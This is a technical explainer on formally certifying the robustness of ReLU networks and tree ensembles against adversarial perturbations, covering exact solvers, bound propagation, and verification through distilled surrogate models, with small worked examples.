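# Certifying the robustness of deep ReLU networks: exact solvers, bound propagation and verification by distillation

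## Robustness certificates and the idea of verifying a surrogate

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. A small, deliberate change to an input can make a neural-network classifier assign it to the wrong class, even when a person would notice no difference. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated range of changes to a given input.

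A computer can quickly produce such a proof for a single decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, but the same proof can require a great deal of computation for a deep neural network. One could instead imitate the network with a simpler model, verify that model, and then extend the proof to the network, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Margins and perturbation sets

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. Suppose the correct class of an input x0 is y. The margin f(x) is the score of class y at x minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier returns y whenever f(x) is positive. The perturbation set contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for x0. Usually these are all the points within a distance ε of x0, where distance is often measured as the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞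 norm). For an image, this means every pixel can change by up to ε independently.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) treats robustness as a minimisation problem in which a verifier looks for the smallest margin over the perturbation set and checks whether it is greater than zero. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. However, any positive lower bound on the minimum is enough for a certificate. The closer the bound is to the true minimum, the tighter it is, and a loose bound can fail to certify a decision that is robust.

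Papers define y differently. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing verifiers, uses the true class. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever class the network assigns to x0, so a network can count as robust at an input it misclassifies. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure for a whole model, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and a verifier also certifies, so it is the same under both definitions.

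All of this is local robustness, which concerns one input at a time. Global robustness is a condition on a whole region of inputs. In the version Fukuda and colleagues use, whenever two inputs in the region differ by at most ε in every coordinate, a chosen output of the network may differ by at most δ. Local robustness keeps one of the two inputs fixed at x0. Because global robustness lets both vary, most verifiers analyze two copies of the network at once.

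The tolerance δ matters because without it, only a constant classifier can be globally robust over a connected input space. Any other classifier has a decision boundary, and points on either side of it can be arbitrarily close. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) uses no tolerance and defines robustness as exact equality, f(x) = f(x + noise), for every input x. Even with a tolerance, global robustness is much harder to verify than local robustness. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) puts the earlier state of the art at 15 ReLU neurons (defined below) and reports reaching 500 with a new method. The certificates discussed from here on are local unless stated otherwise.

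### Boxes and polytopes

The difficulty of the minimisation depends on the shape of the function. A decision tree passes an input down from its root, comparing one coordinate with a threshold at each node and going left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. The inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, because each comparison involves a single coordinate. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these boxes explicitly. The root's box is the whole input space, and each split changes one side of the current box. A decision tree is therefore constant on each of finitely many boxes.

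A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Random forests and gradient boosting machines, the two common kinds, learn differently, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani treat both, once trained, as a sum of trees followed by a simple post-processing step. The overlap of boxes from different trees is also a box, so an ensemble is constant on boxes too, though there may be a great many of them. Minimising the margin of a single tree only requires checking each leaf whose box meets the perturbation set, but ensembles need more sophisticated algorithms.

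Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants. Every layer but the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each coordinate of the result. A unit is off when it outputs 0 and on when it passes z through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is an affine function, that is, a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat faces. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes the polytope around an input as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. A ReLU network is therefore affine on each of finitely many polytopes and continuous where they meet.

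The number of polytopes makes verification difficult. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates a two-dimensional example in which three first-layer units divide the input space into 7 regions and one second-layer unit splits six of them, giving 13. The number of regions grows exponentially with the input dimension and the size of the network, and computing them all is infeasible for most networks. The polytopes' faces can also lie at any angle. *VESPA* (2026), a paper on verifying the decision rules of learning agents, identifies boundaries that do not follow the axes as a reason networks are harder to verify than trees.

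### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and a network whose margin is

f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The square of allowed inputs is the perturbation set around the point (0, 0) with ε = 1. The margin at (0, 0) is 2.5. The two ReLU units have four on/off patterns, and the square's diagonals divide it into four triangles, one for each pattern.

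| Triangle | Units that are on | Margin there | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Top | ReLU(x1 + x2) only | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| Bottom | ReLU(x1 − x2) only | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| Right | both | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, along the edge x1 = 1 |

The margin is affine on each triangle, so its minimum there occurs at a corner. Checking the corners gives the last column. The true minimum over the square is 0.5, which is positive, so the decision is robust.

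Later sections apply each method to this example, and its bound can be compared with 0.5. Four cases are easy to check, but a network with n units can have up to 2^n activation patterns, and verification methods differ largely in how they avoid enumerating them.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a verifier as an algorithm that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also requires that a complete verifier never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. Here "complete" has that stronger sense, so a complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. With a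 time limit, it behaves like an incomplete verifier, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out.

An attack searches for a counterexample and does not try to prove that none exists. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the perturbation set and takes repeated steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, returning to the set whenever a step leaves it. If PGD finds an adversarial example, the classifier is not robust on that set. If it finds none, one may still exist. Chen and colleagues explain that an attack can only give an upper bound on the distance from x0 to the nearest adversarial example, while a certificate needs a lower bound. Szász and colleagues note that a search which answers "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete in their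 sense. It is not sound, as a safety argument requires, because it can answer "true" when an adversarial example exists.

PGD can miss the lowest margin even on the small network. If it starts at (−0.5, 0), in the left triangle, both units are off, so the margin is flat, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. The lowest margin it finds is 2.5, while the true minimum is 0.5. Replacing the constant 2.5 with 1.9 lowers the margin on the right-hand edge to −0.1, so the decision is no longer robust, but the same search from the same start still finds no adversarial example. A few random restarts would fix this in two dimensions, but they are less dependable with hundreds of pixels.

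Tjeng and colleagues measured the shortfall on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, by running PGD and an exact solver on the same networks. For one network trained to be robust, with ε = 0.4 on pixel values between 0 and 1, PGD found errors on 39.22% of the test images and the exact solver found them on 48.98%. The solver proved the remaining images robust. For a network of the same architecture at ε = 0.1, the figures were much closer, at 4.11% and 4.38%. PGD's estimate is therefore sometimes close to the exact figure, but its output alone does not show whether it is.

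*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) tests one image of an eight with both PGD and an exact solver. After 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. The exact solver then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two. This perturbation was in a corner of the permitted set, and over much of the set the gradient pointed elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples of this kind deliberately, training 26 networks with 206 of them and discarding any that a strengthened attack could find.

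One adversarial example inside a certified perturbation set refutes the certificate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, observe that a new adversarial example does not refute a figure such as "90% accuracy under attack", because the figure already allows for failures.

### Verification by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the usual form, which Melis and colleagues trace to Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers, a large "teacher" network turns its scores into a probability for each class, and a smaller "student" learns to match those probabilities, often alongside the true labels. When the student is a decision tree, the procedure can be simpler. Many inputs are collected and labelled with the network's answers, and a tree is fitted to the result. The term can mislead because it also appears in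 "defensive distillation", which was an attempt to make networks harder to attack and involved no verification. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, lists defensive distillation among the defences that later attacks overcame.

Verification by distillation, as the term is used here, has three steps:

1. Build a surrogate, a model that imitates the original network and is easier to verify.
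2. Verify the surrogate.
3. Carry the result back to the original network.

This is a working name for the sequence, not an established method. Papers that take some of the steps use the terms policy extraction or abstraction, and many stop after step 2. The first two steps are attractive because they can make verification more scalable. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), an early example, reports that verifying its extracted trees scales orders of magnitude better than verifying networks directly.

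A surrogate can also be built directly from the network, without training. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives a procedure that rewrites a network controller as a "soft" decision tree computing the same function. Verifying the tree was 21 times faster than verifying the network on one simple control task, and twice as fast on another. This exact equivalence, which a trained surrogate lacks, means that any property proved for the tree also holds for the network, so step 3 needs no further work.

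### Two claims about two functions

Proving that a surrogate is robust does not by itself prove that the original network is robust, because the two are different functions. Melis and colleagues distil a teacher into a student to certify the student. Their certificates cover only the student, which is enough for anyone who intends to use the student.

A proof about a surrogate is more likely to be mistaken for a proof about the network when the network stays in use. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained networks to coordinate groups of five to seven simulated drones and distilled them into decision trees. Fidelity, the share of sampled inputs on which surrogate and original agree, was 97.9%. They translated the trees into a probabilistic model and checked 18 properties with a model checker, an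 automatic verification tool. Sixteen held, and the computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below a threshold of 1%. They tested the original networks in random simulations, and the safety figures were within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. The formal verification therefore covers the tree-based model, while the evidence for the networks comes from sampling. Sampling is reasonable evidence for an average such as a collision rate, but a robustness certificate is a claim about every point in a set, so a single exception that sampling missed would make it false.

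A surrogate's certificate may not hold for the original network, even when the two models agree on almost every input. The small network with 1.9 in place of 2.5 is an example. Its margin is zero or negative only in a thin strip along the right-hand edge, about 2.6% of the square, so a surrogate that always returns the correct class with a constant margin of 1 agrees with it on the other 97.4%. The surrogate is trivially robust and its certificate is valid, but the original network still has counterexamples. Fidelity does not measure the gap, which is the largest difference between the two margins anywhere in the perturbation set. Here the gap is 1.1, reached on the right-hand edge, and it exceeds the margin of 1 that the certificate guarantees.

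## Exact verification of tree ensembles

Verifying a single decision tree exactly takes time proportional to its number of nodes, since it only requires checking the leaves whose boxes intersect the perturbation set. With more trees the problem becomes NP-complete, but the regions where the ensemble's output is constant are still boxes, and all the algorithms below depend on that.

### One tree, then two

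The ℓ∞ distance from x0 to a leaf's box is the largest of the distances in each coordinate. The distance in a coordinate is zero if x0 lies between the box's two sides, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer side. Chen and colleagues compute the ℓ∞ distance to every leaf that gives a wrong answer, and the smallest is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Storing a box for every leaf takes O(nd) time for n nodes and d features. Updating one box while walking through the tree reduces this to O(n), and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) extends the faster version to other measures of distance.

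With two trees, the leaf an input reaches in one can restrict which leaves it can reach in the other. Suppose the margin is the sum of trees A and B below, x0 is (0, 0) and ε is 0.5.

| Leaf | Box | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | x1 ≤ 0.3 | 4 |
| A2 | x1 > 0.3 and x2 ≤ 0.1 | −2 |
| A3 | x1 > 0.3 and x2 > 0.1 | 3 |
| B1 | x2 ≤ 0.2 | 3 |
| B2 | x2 > 0.2 and x1 ≤ 0.8 | −1 |
| B3 | x2 > 0.2 and x1 > 0.8 | −5 |

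The input (0, 0) reaches A1 and B1, so its margin is 7. Leaf B3 is 0.8 away and therefore out of reach. Among the other leaves, the smallest values are −2 in tree A and −1 in tree B. Their sum is −3, which suggests that the decision is not robust. However, A2 needs x2 to be at most 0.1 and B2 needs it to be above 0.2, so no input reaches both. Five pairs of leaves do intersect inside the perturbation set:

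| Pair | Margin |
|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 7 |
| A1 and B2 | 3 |
| A2 and B1 | 1 |
| A3 and B1 | 6 |
| A3 and B2 | 2 |

The true minimum is 1, so the decision is robust. It remains robust for any ε up to 0.8. For larger ε, an input can reach both A3 and B3, where the margin is −2.

### Why ensembles are hard

An ensemble of K trees with n leaves each has up to n^K combinations of leaves, and no known algorithm finds the worst one in polynomial time. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved the problem NP-complete using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all.

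The proof turns each clause into a small tree that tests the clause's three variables, counting a feature above 0.5 as true. With m clauses, each tree outputs 1 when its clause holds and −m when it fails. The outputs sum to m if every clause holds, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails. An input with a positive total therefore exists exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. The proof does not depend on distance, so the problem is hard however one measures the perturbation.

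NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained ensembles can be easier to verify. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, study a related property called a glitch, in which the output jumps and then jumps back as a single feature rises slightly. They prove that detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Their solver-based tool still handled most of the ensembles they tried, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, within about an hour and a half.

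### The integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest adversarial example with a mixed-integer linear program. This is a problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. (Solvers can handle ReLU networks through a similar encoding.) The program has a 0/1 variable for each distinct comparison in the ensemble and a variable for each leaf, which equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf. The constraints do four things:

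- They keep comparisons on the same feature consistent. In the example, let p stand for "x2 ≤ 0.1" and q for "x2 ≤ 0.2". The constraint p ≤ q records that the first implies the second.
- They select exactly one leaf in each tree.
- They make each selected leaf agree with the comparisons on its path. A2 needs p = 1 and B2 needs q = 0, so p ≤ q rules out choosing both.
- They require the selected leaves to add up to a wrong decision.

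The solver then minimises the distance from x0. Users can add their own constraints, for instance that exactly one of several yes/no features is on.

The program's size grows only linearly with the ensemble, but the solving time is hard to predict. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and the solver found its exact distances. They then trained a second ensemble of 1,000 slightly deeper trees, adding adversarial examples with a limited number of altered pixels to the training data at every round. An attacker had to alter more pixels to fool this ensemble, but it was less robust than the first under the ℓ∞ distance. The solver had still not found the second ensemble's exact distances after a day on a six-core machine.

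The exact distances also showed that models that are easier to verify are not necessarily more robust. The ordinary boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust models in a comparison that included a small neural network. The comparison somewhat favours the network because its distances came from an attack, which can miss closer adversarial examples.

### Boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues replaced the integer program with a graph. Each leaf whose box meets the perturbation set is a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes intersect. Boxes of leaves in the same tree never intersect, so a K-clique (K mutually connected nodes) contains one leaf from each of the K trees.

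An edge means that two boxes overlap, but the ensemble requires one input that lies in all K boxes. Such an input exists whenever every two of the boxes overlap. In each coordinate the boxes are intervals, and if every two intervals overlap, the largest left end lies below the smallest right end, so all the intervals share a point. Taking one shared point per coordinate gives an input in every box. Shapes with slanted sides may not have a common point even if every two overlap. For example, three thin strips can form a triangle in which each strip crosses the other two but no point lies in all three.

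The smallest margin is therefore the smallest total value of any K-clique. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, finding it takes at most O(min(n^K, (2Kn)^d)) time. This is polynomial if either K or d is fixed and small, but it is of little help for an image with 784 pixels and an ensemble of 200 trees.

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute a lower bound in levels. The loosest bound adds up the smallest reachable leaf value in each tree, which gave −3 in the example. The next level puts the trees into small groups, typically of two to four, and lists every clique inside each group. Each clique becomes a new node, whose box is the intersection of its leaves' boxes and whose value is the sum of their values. Adding up the smallest node value in each group gives a tighter bound, because it excludes impossible combinations within a group. The procedure can then repeat, treating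 each group as a tree. Stopping early is sound, since ignoring conflicts between groups can only lower the bound. In the example, a single merge gives the exact answer of 1.

The table compares this method with the integer solver on ordinary boosted ensembles. Distances are averages, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Exact distance (solver) | Certified distance (levels) | Solver time per input | Levels time per input |
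|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| webspam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.40 s |
| diabetes | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |

The speed-up ranges from 3.4 times on diabetes to 3,163 times on HIGGS, partly because the faster method computes a bound instead of the exact distance. Across the nine datasets, the certified distance was between 66% and 100% of the exact one. The solver was so slow on HIGGS and MNIST that its averages cover 50 inputs instead of 500. Letting the solver's 0/1 variables take fractional values is a simpler shortcut, but it did much worse. On MNIST it took 332 seconds and certified a distance of only 0.003.

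Robust training also helped. For a 200-tree MNIST ensemble trained to resist perturbations, the method certified 78% of test images at ε = 0.2 and took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the integer solver.

### Veritas: bounds at any time

In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out drawbacks of merging. Merging K trees in pairs takes only about log2(K) steps, but each step can take exponentially more computation than the last, so the algorithm often stalls after a few. Much of the computation does not improve the bound, and the algorithm produces no concrete adversarial example unless the merging finishes.

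Their algorithm, Veritas, builds up one combination of leaves at a time. A partial combination has a leaf from each of the first few trees, and these leaves must share a common box. Its score is the sum of their values plus an optimistic estimate for the trees still to come, namely the most damaging leaf in each that overlaps the box so far. Veritas always extends the partial combination with the most damaging score. (This is the A* algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.)

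On the example, the search starts with these scores:

- A1: 4 − 1 = 3, using B2.
- A2: −2 + 3 = 1, because only B1 overlaps it.
- A3: 3 − 1 = 2, using B2.

A2 has the lowest score, so Veritas extends it first. Its only possible extension is B1, which completes the combination with a margin of 1. Every other score is higher, so 1 is the minimum, and the search never extends A1 or A3.

On a large ensemble the search may run out of time, but it still gives a certificate if the lowest score on its list is positive. The estimates never exceed the true values, so the true minimum cannot be lower than that score. To get an upper bound as well, Veritas gives the estimates less weight, which favours nearly complete combinations. Each completed combination yields an actual input, whose margin is an upper bound on the true minimum. The two bounds approach each other as the search continues and Veritas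 restores the weight. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas finds exact answers more often than earlier methods, gives tighter bounds when it does not, and is orders of magnitude faster.

Veritas also handles questions about two inputs or two ensembles, by maximising the difference between the two outputs under chosen constraints. If the constraints force the inputs to be equal, the maximum is the largest difference between the two ensembles' outputs on any single input.

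### Training ensembles that are easy to verify

Another option is to restrict training to ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature, in different trees, are more than 2ε apart. An attacker can move a feature anywhere within an interval of width 2ε, so the feature can cross thresholds in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and do not interfere with each other.

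The two trees above break this condition because their thresholds on x2, 0.1 and 0.2, are far less than 2ε = 1 apart. This is why the attacker could not reach A2 and B2 together. Such conflicts make ensembles hard to verify, and the large-spread condition removes them.

Calzavara and colleagues first applied the idea to hard voting, in which each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. The verifier finds the smallest perturbation that flips each tree's vote, sorts these perturbations by size and combines the smallest until the flipped votes form a majority. If the combined perturbation is larger than ε, the decision is robust. This takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total. With the ℓ∞ distance, the verifier only has to count the trees whose votes an attacker can flip, because changes to different features do not add up.

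Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In the reported tests, any two trees from a standard random forest violated the large-spread condition, because trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most informative features. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is also NP-hard. The proposed training algorithm therefore picks trees greedily and shifts thresholds that are too close together, which can reduce accuracy.

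*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extends the method to boosted trees, which output numbers instead of votes. Verification is even simpler for the ℓ∞ distance, because the verifier only has to add up the values of the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree. This is the crude sum that gave −3 instead of 1 for trees A and B, but it is exact in a large-spread ensemble because an attacker can reach all those leaves at once. Computing it takes linear time.

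When the distance adds up the changes to different features, the attacker must divide a budget among the trees. Some attacks use little of the budget but change the score little, while others use more and change it more. With hard voting, the attacks that use the least budget are always the best, because every vote counts the same, but with boosted trees the problem is NP-hard even under the large-spread condition. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, prove this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of positive integers add up to exactly G. For each integer s, they build a one-split tree on its own feature, which adds s to the score once the feature passes s. Passing the threshold uses just under s of the budget. An attacker who has a budget of G and needs a score of G succeeds only when the chosen integers total exactly G. In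 practice the verifier solves such cases by dynamic programming, which is fast when the budget, in whole units, is small.

The next table gives accuracy, then certified accuracy, for ensembles of 101 trees on two-class versions of three datasets. The ± marks inputs that SILVA, an existing exact verifier, could not settle within a second.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary forest | Large-spread, hard voting | Large-spread, boosted |
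|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.015 | 0.96 / 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| MNIST, 0.015 | 0.99 / 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Webspam, 0.0006 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.96 |

With hard voting, the large-spread condition does not reduce accuracy on MNIST but lowers it by nine percentage points on Webspam. On a malware dataset, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Boosting recovers most of the lost accuracy, probably because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For ℓ∞ perturbations, large-spread boosted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary boosted ensembles tuned in the same way, and for the other distances they were at most three points less accurate. They are also often more robust, because an attacker can exploit each feature in only one tree.

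Verification is usually much faster with the new method than with SILVA. For 500 Fashion-MNIST images at ε = 0.015, the new method took 4 seconds, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary boosted ensemble of the same size. SILVA was sometimes just as fast, though, and on MNIST at ε = 0.01 it took 1 second while the new method took 13.

These perturbations are all small, and the largest ℓ∞ value tested was 0.03. The condition becomes more restrictive as ε grows. At ε = 0.2, where Chen and colleagues certified 78% of MNIST images, thresholds would have to be more than 0.4 apart. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, at most three trees could then split on the same pixel.

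### Born-again trees: exact distillation

A single tree is easy to verify, so another approach is to replace the ensemble with one tree. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest tree that returns the same class as the ensemble on every input, so a robustness certificate for the tree also holds for the ensemble. The name comes from a 1996 method by Breiman and Shang, which trained a tree on data generated by an ensemble and only approximated the ensemble.

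Trees A and B have such a replacement. Their combined margin is negative only where x1 > 0.8 and x2 > 0.2, so two comparisons are enough:

1. If x1 ≤ 0.8, return the correct class.
2. Otherwise, return the correct class if x2 ≤ 0.2 and the wrong class if not.

This tree has three leaves, while the two original trees have six in total. The only leaf that predicts the wrong class is 0.8 away from (0, 0), matching the exact robustness radius found earlier. The tree reproduces the ensemble's decisions but not its margins, which a robustness certificate doesn't need.

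Finding the smallest tree that matches the ensemble is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. Even checking that a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. The algorithm of Vidal and colleagues builds a tree that is guaranteed to match, so it needs no separate check.

It begins by extending every threshold in the ensemble across the whole input space, which cuts the space into a grid of cells. The ensemble is constant on each cell. Trees A and B have two thresholds on each feature and so produce a 3 × 3 grid of 9 cells. A region is any box made up of neighbouring cells, and this grid has 36 of them. The algorithm finds the depth Φ of the shallowest matching tree for each region:

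- If every cell in the region has the same class, Φ = 0, because a single leaf is enough.
- Otherwise, try every threshold that splits the region in two. Each split needs a depth of 1 plus the larger Φ of the two parts, and Φ is the smallest depth that any split achieves.

The algorithm uses dynamic programming, storing the answer for each region and reusing it. It also saves work because a smaller region never needs a deeper tree than a larger one containing it. For a given feature, moving the threshold to the right therefore never decreases the depth needed on the left or increases the depth needed on the right, so a binary search finds the best split. The number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of features.

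Vidal and colleagues tested the method on random forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep, on six datasets with 7 to 17 features. The forests averaged 51 leaves. The shallowest equivalent trees had an average depth of 9.3, well below the worst case, which is the summed depth of all the trees in the forest. These trees averaged 567 leaves, while trees built to minimise leaves instead of depth averaged 227. Tree size varied widely between datasets. On one dataset the tree had 20 leaves and the forest had 43, while on a breast cancer dataset the tree had 2,279 and the forest had 61. Minimising depth on the breast cancer data took 39 seconds, and minimising leaves took about 23 minutes.

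Many of these leaves cover regions that contain no training data. Pruning them cut the average to 33 leaves and barely changed accuracy on held-out data (0.803 against 0.804). But the pruned tree may disagree with the forest in the regions it simplified, and an adversarial example could lie there, so its certificates no longer apply to the forest. A faster method keeps the guarantee but may not find the smallest tree. It chooses splits from a random sample of cells and creates a leaf only after an integer solver proves that the whole region has one class. The resulting trees were about 20% larger on average, and the method ran in under a minute on a dataset with 50 features.

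Verifying a forest through a born-again tree is still computationally hard, but the hard step, building the tree, happens only once. This helps when there are many inputs to certify, as long as the tree stays small enough to build. The forests in these tests were far smaller than the 200-tree image classifiers that Chen and colleagues verified.

Exact distillation works for tree ensembles because an ensemble is constant on each of finitely many pieces, and these pieces are unions of boxes whose sides lie at known thresholds. A tree with enough leaves can therefore reproduce the ensemble exactly by comparing one feature at a time, and the algorithm has only finitely many splits to consider. In a ReLU network, by contrast, scores generally vary within each piece and the boundaries can be slanted.

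## Incomplete verification by bound propagation

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of the exact value. It certifies the decision if the bound is positive and otherwise returns "unknown". Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, count a robust input that the verifier fails to certify as a false negative. The certified accuracy an incomplete verifier reports can therefore be too low, but never too high.

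Most incomplete verifiers use bound propagation, which computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, and uses these ranges to bound the margin. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural controllers, describes the linear form of bound propagation as the basis of state-of-the-art verifiers.

The two units in the small network from the first section have inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and outputs r1 and r2. The margin is 2.5 − r1 − r2, and its true minimum over the square is 0.5.

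### Intervals and layer norms

Interval bound propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for each unit. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The new lower bound is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, and the new upper bound is W⁺u + W⁻l + b. The bounds swap for negative weights because a larger input then gives a smaller result. At a ReLU, the verifier applies the ReLU function to both bounds.

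In the example, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so r1 and r2 range from 0 to 2. The margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, and the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because it allows both units to output 2 at once, although r1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and r2 only at (1, −1). Interval propagation ignores how units depend on the same input. It therefore needs very little computation, but Le and colleagues note that its ranges often become uninformative in deep networks.

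A different bound comes from the network's Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by distance d changes the output by at most K·d. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an affine layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix. The product of these norms is therefore a valid K, and the margin over the perturbation set is at least f(x0) − Kε.

For the ℓ∞ distance, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both layers of the example have norm 2, so K = 4 and the bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, the same as with intervals. Euclidean distance gives a better bound in this example because the first layer only rotates, reflects and scales the square, so it stretches every vector by exactly its norm. Each layer has Euclidean norm √2, so K = 2, and the corners of the square are √2 from the centre, which gives a bound of 2.5 − 2√2 ≈ −0.33.

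Trained layers usually stretch some directions much more than others, and multiplying their norms assumes the worst direction in every layer at once. Le and colleagues computed a product of 215.6 for one image decoder. They could certify the decoder only after they trained it further with a penalty on the product, which reduced the product to 25.5.

### Triangles and backward substitution

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence that intervals discard. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and r = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and r = 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a triangle:

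- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the top edge gives the bound r ≤ z/2 + 1. At z = 0 the relaxed unit can output any value from 0 to 1, while the real unit outputs 0.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is r ≥ αz, which holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. DeepPoly, from the same period, uses the same rule.

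The verifier then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with one of its lines. To get a lower bound, use the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Substitute the affine formula for that layer's inputs, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
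4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's input x remains.
5. Minimise the resulting function w·x + c over the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ distance the minimum is w·x0 + c − ε(|w1| + |w2| + …).

Step 2 needs l and u for every unit. The verifier first finds them by running the same procedure on each hidden unit, starting with the earliest layer. For m layers of n units, the total time is O(m²n³).

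In the example both outputs have coefficient −1, so both need their upper lines:

f(x) ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z1 + z2)/2 = 0.5 − x1.

The minimum over the square is −0.5, which is 1 higher than the interval bound because x2 enters the two units with opposite signs and cancels. This is still negative, so the answer remains "unknown".

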